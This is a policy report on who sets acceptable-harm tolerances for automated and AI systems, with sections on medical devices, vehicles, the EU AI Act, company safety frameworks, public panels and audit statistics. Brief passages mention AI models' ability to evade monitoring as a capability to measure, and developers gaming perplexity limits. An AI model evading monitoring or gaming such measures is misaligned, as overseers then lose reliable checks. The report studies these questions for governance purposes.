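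For automated insulin dosing, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device. The controls for the glucose sensor are close to a complete harm criterion. When the sensor shows a value below 70 mg/dL, its reading should be within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. The maker has to test this on patients and calculate a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of readings within that margin, and the bound must exceed 85%. In the notation of the Seldonian constraint, the harm is a low reading that is off by more than 15 mg/dL, τ is 15% and δ is 5%. The controls set similar limits for other ranges. They also require that the true value never be above 180 mg/dL when the sensor shows less than 70 mg/dL.

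No such numbers apply to the software that turns those readings into doses. Its maker must supply clinical data showing performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", for the people who will use it. The agency therefore sets the tolerance for low blood sugar product by product, after seeing the evidence. It created both sets of controls through a procedure that lets a company ask it to classify a new type of device and has no public comment period.

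Rules for automated vehicles mix numbers with comparisons to human drivers. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable when another vehicle cuts in, the regulation uses a formula. The system has to avoid the collision if the time left before impact is longer than

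v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before the brakes work. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of just under 12 metres. The system may hit a car that cuts in closer than that, as long as it does what it can to reduce the impact.

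The regulation also contains a model of a careful and competent driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. These figures determine which crashes count as the system's fault. National governments agreed on them at the UN, and industry groups took part in the drafting. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation that would cover automated driving more broadly. It would rely heavily on safety cases, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough.

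Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria and defends them to the approval authority. A footnote gives a suggested criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport.

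In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer overall. Parliament set the baseline and left the details to the minister, who must consult representatives of the industry, road users and road-safety groups. The government invited evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

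### Article 9 and the provider's own judgment

The AI Act classes systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education as high-risk. Article 9 requires their providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It also requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". That sentence does not specify who judges, but because the duty falls on the provider, the provider judges first and a regulator can challenge the result afterwards.

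Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider must therefore choose something like g and τ before testing, but the Act supplies neither and does not require the provider to ask job applicants or borrowers what they would accept. These duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

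Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details of the AI Act. The European Commission has asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers can comply in other ways, but they then have to prove more themselves. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery makers may for now also rely on these standards for a similar presumption under the EU's machinery law.

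The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. These bodies send experts to Joint Technical Committee 21, which drafts the AI standards, and vote on its drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, looked up the committee's members in early 2025. It found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies and about one in ten came from civil society. European bodies for consumers and trade unions can take part but have no vote. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards body during a consultation of some weeks, but doing so takes time and technical knowledge.

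The committee fell behind schedule. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed drafts to small drafting groups and allowed publication without a second vote if the first was favourable. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

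One standard, EN 18286:2026, has reached the Official Journal. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on Ingenieros.es. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. A separate document, drafted as prEN 18228, covers risk management under Article 9. Providers will get the presumption of conformity for Article 9 only when the Commission cites that document too.

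Even then, providers may not find a tolerance in it. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but deliberately does not specify acceptable levels. A standard of this type requires providers to write down their tolerance and apply it consistently, but lets them choose the number.

### Thresholds that AI companies write themselves

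The main documents setting harm criteria for the most capable general-purpose models are frontier safety frameworks. In each one, a company describes the catastrophic risks it tracks, the model capabilities that would make those risks serious, and the safeguards it would then add. The thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than how often it causes harm.

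Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossibly high standard does not fully explain the low scores. However, the grades involve judgment, and they measure companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. Companies also revise their frameworks often.

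Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on their risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information shared through industry forums. No company described a process for setting a risk tolerance.

The tolerances themselves are incomplete. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both companies specify how large a disaster has to be, but neither states what probability of one it would accept. The insulin calculator's criterion would have the same gap if it defined dangerously low blood sugar but not how many episodes a patient may have. No company set a measurable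 limit for its safeguards in use, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

Some limits also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta's commitment to stop development applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry, since each company's lapse gives the others a reason to relax their own standards.

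Laws increasingly refer to these frameworks while leaving much of their content to the companies. California requires large developers to publish one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define and justify their own criteria for accepting systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, explains that signatories must also assign people within the company responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking that risk.

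### A proposed common limit

In November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit could rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

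The measure they favour is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of writing:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

N is the number of pieces of text in the test, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

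Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not include a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but do not propose a procedure. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

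Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, welcomed the idea of shared measures on 4 December but objected to relying on this one. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the first problem is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures:

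| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model. The capability index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI hardly disputes the basic point. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), OpenAI's Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the measure's weaknesses.

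Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues agree, giving the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would still predict ordinary text poorly. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, and that a limit on perplexity would help somewhat alongside other measures.

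The third objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would make the measure harder to evade, but somebody would still have to set a tolerance for each.

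### Who decides in each domain

In the table, "consulted" means that members of the public or their representatives had a formal chance to comment on the criterion, whether or not their comments changed anything.

| Domain | Decider | Measure | Tolerance | Public consulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden AI practices, EU | Parliament and Council | Whether a system does a listed thing | None for most; "reasonable and adequate" safeguards for image generators | Yes, before the original Act |
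| Aircraft systems, US and EU | Aviation regulators | Catastrophic failures per flight hour | About 10⁻⁹ for each kind of failure | Yes, on draft rules |
| Hiring, US | Four federal agencies | Ratio of selection rates | At least 0.80, as a guide | Yes, 1977–78 |
| Glucose sensors, US | FDA | Share of readings close to a laboratory value | Over 85% for low readings, with 95% confidence | No comment period |
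| Insulin-dosing software, US | FDA, for each product | Clinical performance | "Appropriate, as determined by FDA" | No comment period |
| Motorway lane-keeping, UN | National governments | Foreseeable and preventable collisions | None | Only through governments and interest groups |
| Fully automated vehicles, EU | Manufacturer, with official approval | Deaths per hour, or another measure | 10⁻⁷ suggested | On the regulation, not on each manufacturer's criteria |
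| Automated vehicles, Britain | Parliament, then the transport secretary | Safety compared with human drivers | At least as safe as careful and competent ones | Yes, evidence invited in 2025 |
| High-risk AI, EU | Provider | Provider's choice | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Not required; the public can comment on draft standards |
| Most capable AI models | Each company | Mostly model capabilities | In words, without a probability | Almost never |
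| Proposed limit on superintelligence | AI companies jointly | Perplexity and other measures | Not yet set | No procedure proposed |

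## Who should set them?

A company, a regulator and a panel of patients might all choose the same tolerance for an insulin calculator, but patients could still object to the company choosing it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes how well a system pursues its objectives from "by what right those objectives are set and enforced". Abiri argues that social media companies gave far more people a way to publish, yet the public questioned why a handful of firms should make the rules for speech.

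Legitimacy in this sense depends on whether the people subject to a criterion have authorised whoever sets it, directly or through representatives they can remove, and whether they are told the reasons for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades legitimacy from "strong", where a legislature decides after public reasoning, to "failing", where private actors hold something like government power and are not accountable to the people affected.

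But a body with proper authority can still choose badly. It also needs knowledge, reasonable speed, the ability to revise a criterion when evidence changes, and resistance to capture (being steered by parties that profit from the result). The table gives rough judgments for typical cases.

| Candidate | Legitimacy | Knowledge | Speed | Resistance to capture | Ability to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
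| Legislature | High | Low on technical matters | Slow | Medium | Low |
| Specialist regulator | Medium; higher with clear instructions | High in established fields | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Standards body | Low | High | Slow | Low | Medium |
| Developer | Low | Highest about its own system | Fast | Very low | High, in either direction |
| Deployer | Low; higher for a doctor with a consenting patient | High about local conditions | Fast | Low | High |
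| Affected public | High, if selection is fair | High about the harm, low about methods | Medium | High with random selection | Low, unless the panel is permanent |
| Courts | Medium | Limited to the case before them | Slow | High | Low |

### Legislatures and regulators

Setting a tolerance means deciding whose injuries other people will put up with. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should make such decisions. Of the seven candidates, only a legislature reliably consists of such people, so on this argument it should set the tolerance.

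However, most legislators know little about error rates, and a bill can take longer to pass than a model stays on the market. The usual solution is to delegate the decision. US administrative law lets Congress delegate a decision to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) applies the same idea to risk thresholds, although its subject is delegation to AI systems. Britain's standard of a careful and competent human driver is a principle of this kind. A law that requires only "acceptable" risk, as Article 9 of the AI Act does, delegates the whole value judgment.

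Somebody then has to turn the principle into a number, which requires technical staff and evidence from many companies. A specialist regulator has both, and it answers to ministers and courts for how it uses them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set limits on the risk from the most capable AI models.

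The main worry is that companies will capture their regulator, because it gets much of its information from them. Public consultation can help, but only if officials respond to what people tell them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI risk, and found that policymakers in all three did not listen or respond to public concerns. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for rejecting the main proposals would be a modest remedy, since a court could then check whether it had considered those proposals.

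### Standards bodies and developers

Members of a standards committee often know more about testing than a regulator's staff do, and a common standard spares manufacturers from meeting a different limit in every country. These would be sufficient reasons to let the committee set the criteria if the choice were purely technical. But deciding how much harm to tolerate is a value judgment, voters cannot remove committee members, and business supplies most of the members of Europe's AI standards committee. Defenders can reply that such committees should handle only methods of measurement, but this works only if measurement can be separated from the choice of values.

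A developer knows its system before anyone else does and can tighten a limit quickly. It also has a reputation to protect, and if that incentive is strong enough, it will choose a sensible limit without being ordered to. But a looser limit gets the product to market sooner, and the people the product harms may never find out which company was responsible. Companies can constrain themselves with written rules, appeals and outside panels, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about users' posts. Abiri grants that such procedures make decisions less arbitrary, but they do not justify the company having that power in the first place.

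### Deployers and courts

How much harm is acceptable depends partly on the fallback, which the deployer usually knows best. A hospital, for example, can tell whether its night staff could take over from a dosing tool. A doctor also has a professional duty to the patient and can ask what the patient prefers, so there is a good case for leaving much of the choice of harm criteria for insulin dosing to doctors and patients. The case is far weaker for an employer, who gains from a hiring tool and suffers none of the harm to applicants it wrongly rejects.

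Deployers may also know less than this argument assumes. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. A rule that lets deployers tighten limits but never loosen them would deal with the employer's conflict of interest, but it would not give deployers the information they lack.

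The argument for courts is that any criterion written in advance will miss some harms. Judges hear from people who have been harmed, and they are more independent of industry than most regulators. They can build a standard case by case, as the Court of Appeal did for British workplace safety in 1949. But someone must first be hurt, discover the cause and be able to afford a lawsuit, and a ruling about one hospital rarely gives other hospitals a numerical limit to follow. Courts are better suited to what Abiri calls a second look, an impartial review that can correct both an individual decision and the rule behind it.

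### The affected public

People affected by a system's mistakes usually did not choose the risk, so they have a claim to a say in it. They also notice harms that designers overlook. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked at Britain's 2023 AI summit whether it was not "existential" for a woman to be threatened by explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner. A criterion written only to prevent mass casualties would not cover that harm.

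Few members of the public could choose an error allowance directly, but a statistician can translate the options into outcomes that patients can compare. For example, patients can say whether they would accept three more hours of high blood sugar a week in exchange for one fewer episode of low blood sugar a month.

A more practical difficulty is that organisers often consult people other than those affected. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the official record of a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The "external stakeholders" named in that record include caseworkers, agency leaders, charitable foundations and a family court judge. Researchers separately documented the concerns of affected families, but no official document records the county considering or rejecting them. Even when organisers do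 consult affected people, those people may decide little. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and found that most efforts asked people about particular settings and did not let them make the key design decisions. A panel that can choose τ, but not the harm measure or whether to use the system at all, is in the same position.

#### WeBuildAI

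Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave participants more control in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes on surplus food, on a system for suggesting which organisation should receive each donation. The data came from three employees, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers. Each participant built a computer model of their own priorities, and the system counted each model's output as that participant's vote on each donation. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved their sense of procedural fairness.

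The votes were only recommendations to the charity, and 23 people with a shared interest in one charity are an easier group to work with than lenders and rejected borrowers. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* raises a deeper objection, using the example of assigning pupils to schools. Adding up individual preferences may hinder distributive justice, because people can rank the options they are given but cannot ask for better ones.

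#### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated levels of support in the two groups:

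score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.723. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72 and the statement narrowly failed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses that objection, because a statement with 95% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller one scores only 0.285. But it protects only groups that can be identified from the voting data. A small minority spread across both groups could lose every vote, and the researchers could not balance the sample by race.

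They then trained one experimental model on the public's rules and another on rules written by Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. However, the researchers still controlled parts of the process. They wrote 21 opening statements, excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They also dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", because training on a written rule could not give the model a way to report it. The result did not oblige Anthropic to change its commercial models. A rule such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", one of the opening statements, also doesn't specify how much failure is acceptable.

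#### Citizens' assemblies

Newer experiments rely more on discussion than on votes. In Ireland, a patients' organisation ran a jury of 24 people, representative of the population, from September to December 2024. The jury made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times article *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In French-speaking Switzerland, organisers at the technical university EPFL started from 7,000 random addresses and assembled 40 residents, who made 20 proposals on issues including privacy, transparency and human control. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the proposals as a "compass" for policymakers.

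California opened an online programme to every resident in May 2026. Participants most strongly supported making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions". Because residents chose whether to join, those with strong views were probably more likely to take part, a bias that random selection is meant to prevent.

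All three gave advice that governments were free to ignore. They show that ordinary people can discuss AI for months and agree on priorities, but they are poor evidence about whether such a panel could set a tolerance. *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, from the University of Edinburgh, describes a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders in spring 2026, whose report calls for a permanent UK citizens' assembly on AI.

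### What experts prefer

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts, most of them from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Of these, 166 took part, and about 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds, rating their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

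| Who should set thresholds for advanced AI? | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and companies, for example with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (+1.54). When asked whose input should count, they gave academic institutions +1.43, the people most affected +1.04 and the general public +0.66. About a quarter of those who stated their sector were academics, which may partly explain the high score for academic institutions. A parallel public consultation drew only 45 people, at least three of whom had also taken the survey, so it can't show what the public thinks.

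A panel that includes everybody is easy to support, but that support doesn't show how its members would settle a disagreement. Still, broad discussion can change which harms count. For *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) first drafted categories covering malicious use of AI capabilities. After workshops with people from companies, universities, government and civil society, they added large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

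Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Depending on the type of risk, 51% to 78% agreed that red lines set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards organisation, would effectively reduce it. Respondents judged whether the measure would work, not who should set the red lines, and had to assume that the law required it and a competent regulator oversaw it. Only 76 of the 303 invited experts replied, and 7.9% of respondents came from industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited.

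### Can anyone separate the value choice from the measurement?

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority settle the value choice before any measurement by publishing the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs over which that limit applies. A statistical test then determines whether the system passes. They write the maximum failure rate as δ, which is the tolerance, τ, in this report.

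They argue that nobody can work out an acceptable failure rate from training data or a system's behaviour, so somebody must choose one before a test can have a pass mark. If the developer chooses, the choice becomes part of its training objective, where outsiders cannot contest it. They therefore say a public authority should set the rate first. They compare it to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. Koessler and colleagues give another reason to set limits on risk, which is that a limit makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk its product poses is acceptable.

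Levy and Perl do not specify how the authority should decide, except that it must be able to defend its process to the people affected. In their own example, an emergency-braking system, they skip this process and use aviation's figure for catastrophic failures.

One number is rarely enough in any case. In the braking example, the regulator divides the tolerance among several causes of failure, weighting each by how often it occurs. Suppose the limit is one failure per million hours, sensor noise is always present, glare occurs in 10% of hours, and a scratched lens affects 1%. The regulator could allow 0.5 failures per million hours from noise, 2.5 per million hours of glare and 25 per million hours with a scratched lens:

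1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 25 = 1

The average rate meets the limit, but someone who always drives with a scratched lens faces more than 25 times the permitted rate, so the engineering calculation also determines who bears the risk.

The available tests can also change what the authority specifies. Levy and Perl's test assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, but the scores often did not when they tested language models with random typing errors. They suggest that testers can then switch to a related set of inputs, such as text with words replaced by others of similar meaning, for which the assumption usually holds. The resulting statistic is valid, but it measures a different risk and gives no assurance to someone who mistypes a question. Levy and Perl want testers to mark what the certificate leaves out, and say that high-risk uses may need full coverage. But they also want regulators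 and developers to choose the range of inputs together, which gives the developer a part in the supposedly public stage. The test also cannot check a limit on unfairness, because it measures whether small changes to an input alter the result.

General-purpose models make the separation harder still. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold: the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Such a limit is clear about values, but current estimates of the risk are highly unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Their advice to companies has three steps:

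1. Choose a tolerable level of risk.
2. Work out which model capabilities would probably exceed it, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down.
3. Base decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it takes many guesses to get from the value choice to the test. Raman and colleagues warn that capability tests can include a risk tolerance without stating it. An evaluator who passes any model that helps novices with fewer than a fifth of the steps towards a weapon is making a judgment about acceptable risk, whatever the official limit is.

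The separation therefore works well where people agree on how to measure the harm, as with the accuracy of glucose sensors. Elsewhere, it is more useful as a rule about who makes the final decision. The authority describes the harm in ordinary language, the testers report how much of it they can measure, and the authority must approve any substitute measure or narrower definition. Without that approval, testers would make the value choice themselves, probably without intending to.

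### Red lines across borders

AI models cross borders easily, so some people want international limits. In September 2025, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI uses and behaviours that pose unacceptable risks. The Future Society, a non-profit that co-launched the campaign, continued the discussion that December at the Athens Roundtable, held in London. The 76 experts who met there behind closed doors came from 16 countries and included people from governments, AI companies and civil society.

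The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists seven areas that came out of the discussion, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and AI that decides criminal sentences. The specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus. Participants expected the work to fall to several institutions:

- Courts could interpret existing weapons treaties to cover AI.
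- The OECD could develop shared definitions.
- Standards bodies could turn red lines into technical requirements.
- Governments could set acceptable levels of risk, and licensed private certifiers could check that companies meet them.

The proposal for licensed certifiers resembles Levy and Perl's separation, and has the same weakness if the certifiers also choose what to measure. Some participants doubted that the United Nations could agree on strong limits for autonomous weapons when it has so many non-democratic members. Any limit on acceptable self-improvement will also be partly arbitrary, because AI systems already help to improve other AI systems.

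A red line sets the tolerance for a harm at zero, but somebody still has to decide what counts as crossing it, which reopens the argument about tolerances. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, proposes that a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. The paper concedes that several candidates fail these criteria. Whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows, and countries disagree about what counts as defamation or discrimination. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

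The red-lines campaign also has to show that it is legitimate, because no electorate chose the 76 experts. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that the United States and China would each gain from a shared slowdown but will keep racing if they doubt each other. Evaluators who are hired by AI companies and apply the companies' own thresholds cannot remove that doubt. An assembly might, but only if both governments trusted how it chose its members, and neither has agreed to follow such an assembly's decisions.

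### Dividing the job

No candidate does well on every test, so the most promising schemes divide the work among them. A legislature could decide which harms count, whom the criterion protects and the lowest level of protection the law permits (the floor). A regulator would express the floor in numbers and review them on fixed dates, after hearing from a randomly selected panel whose proposals it must answer. Developers would supply evidence about what is achievable but would have no vote. Deployers and the people they serve could ask for more protection than the floor provides, but not less.

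For a single harm, if the law sets a tolerance of 2%, a hospital may choose any tolerance from zero to 2%, and a system that meets the hospital's limit also meets the law's. The same applies to the error allowance. Koessler and colleagues note that something similar already exists in the United States, where oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

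When reducing one harm can increase another, as with low and high blood sugar, the law needs a separate limit for each. Together, the two limits may rule out every available system, leaving the patient on the fallback. The law also has to define tightening a limit as increasing protection for the person at risk. A bank that tolerates fewer unpaid loans makes itself safer but turns away more people who would have repaid.

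Experts were neutral on average about a divided scheme (−0.03), but in the version Schuett and colleagues described, governments set the outer bounds and AI companies, rather than users, set the individual thresholds. Giving users the choice is safer when they share the interests of the people affected, as doctors mostly do. Employers have little reason to go beyond the law to protect applicants they will never meet, so in hiring the legal minimum would usually be the whole criterion, and the legislature would have to set it accordingly.

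## How much evidence does it take to check a guarantee from outside?

An auditor can check a safety claim much as the Seldonian safety test does, by running the system on cases that the developer did not use to build or choose it. The amount of evidence needed is easiest to calculate if the developer is honest and the system behaves the same in an audit as in use, but an auditor cannot always count on either.

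Nobody can test a claim that a system is simply "safe". The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that a claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A testable claim has the form "the failure rate is below τ, with confidence 1 − δ, under these operating conditions". In an audit, δ is the accepted chance of passing a system whose failure rate is τ or higher. The failure rate also needs a unit, such as failures per dose or per day. If an insulin calculator gives four doses a day, a 1% chance per dose of causing dangerously low blood sugar means an episode about every 25 days.

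### Counting failures

Suppose a system's true failure rate is exactly τ. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − τ)ⁿ. The auditor makes n large enough to bring this chance down to δ:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − τ)

With τ = 1% and δ = 5%, the auditor needs 299 cases. If some cases fail, it can use the exact bound that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n cases, the bound U is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures would be exactly δ:

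Σ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, adding up the terms from i = 0 to i = k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. The system passes if U is no higher than τ. With the same τ and δ, allowing one failure raises the required number of cases to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance. If it runs 299 cases, sees one failure and then adds another 174, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing rather than 5%.

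| Tolerance | Failure-free cases, 95% confidence | Failure-free cases, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Cutting the tolerance to a tenth requires about ten times as many cases, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

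The exact bound needs far fewer cases than Hoeffding's inequality, which would require almost 15,000 failure-free cases at τ = 1% and 95% confidence. Hoeffding's margin is the same size whether failures are common or rare, while the exact bound is tighter when failures are rare because rare events vary little from sample to sample. For ten failures in 1,000 cases, Hoeffding gave an upper bound of 4.9%, and the exact method gives about 1.7%.

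Small audits often reject systems that meet the tolerance. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would still fail about one audit in four. For a system with a 0.5% failure rate to pass four times out of five, the auditor needs about 1,940 cases and can allow up to 12 failures.

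These numbers assume independent cases. For a claim about patients in general, a thousand days of records from ten patients are closer to ten independent cases, because a calculator that works badly for one patient may fail her day after day. The auditor must also be able to detect failures. If it misses half of them, 299 apparently clean cases show only that the failure rate is below 2%.

### Stating the conditions

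deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, makes the operating conditions part of the claim. What he calls a conformance claim specifies:

- the exact version of the model, with its prompts, tools, memory and resource limits
- the mix of situations in which the deployer expects to use it
- the tolerance, and the error allowance (which he writes as α)
- how long the claim lasts, and how strictly someone monitors the system in the meantime
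- the fallback, and the kinds of rule that may decide when the system acts

The claim lapses if the version changes, the monitor raises an alarm or the time runs out. deVadoss contrasts this with conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act, which takes place before a system goes on the market and has no confidence level or expiry date.

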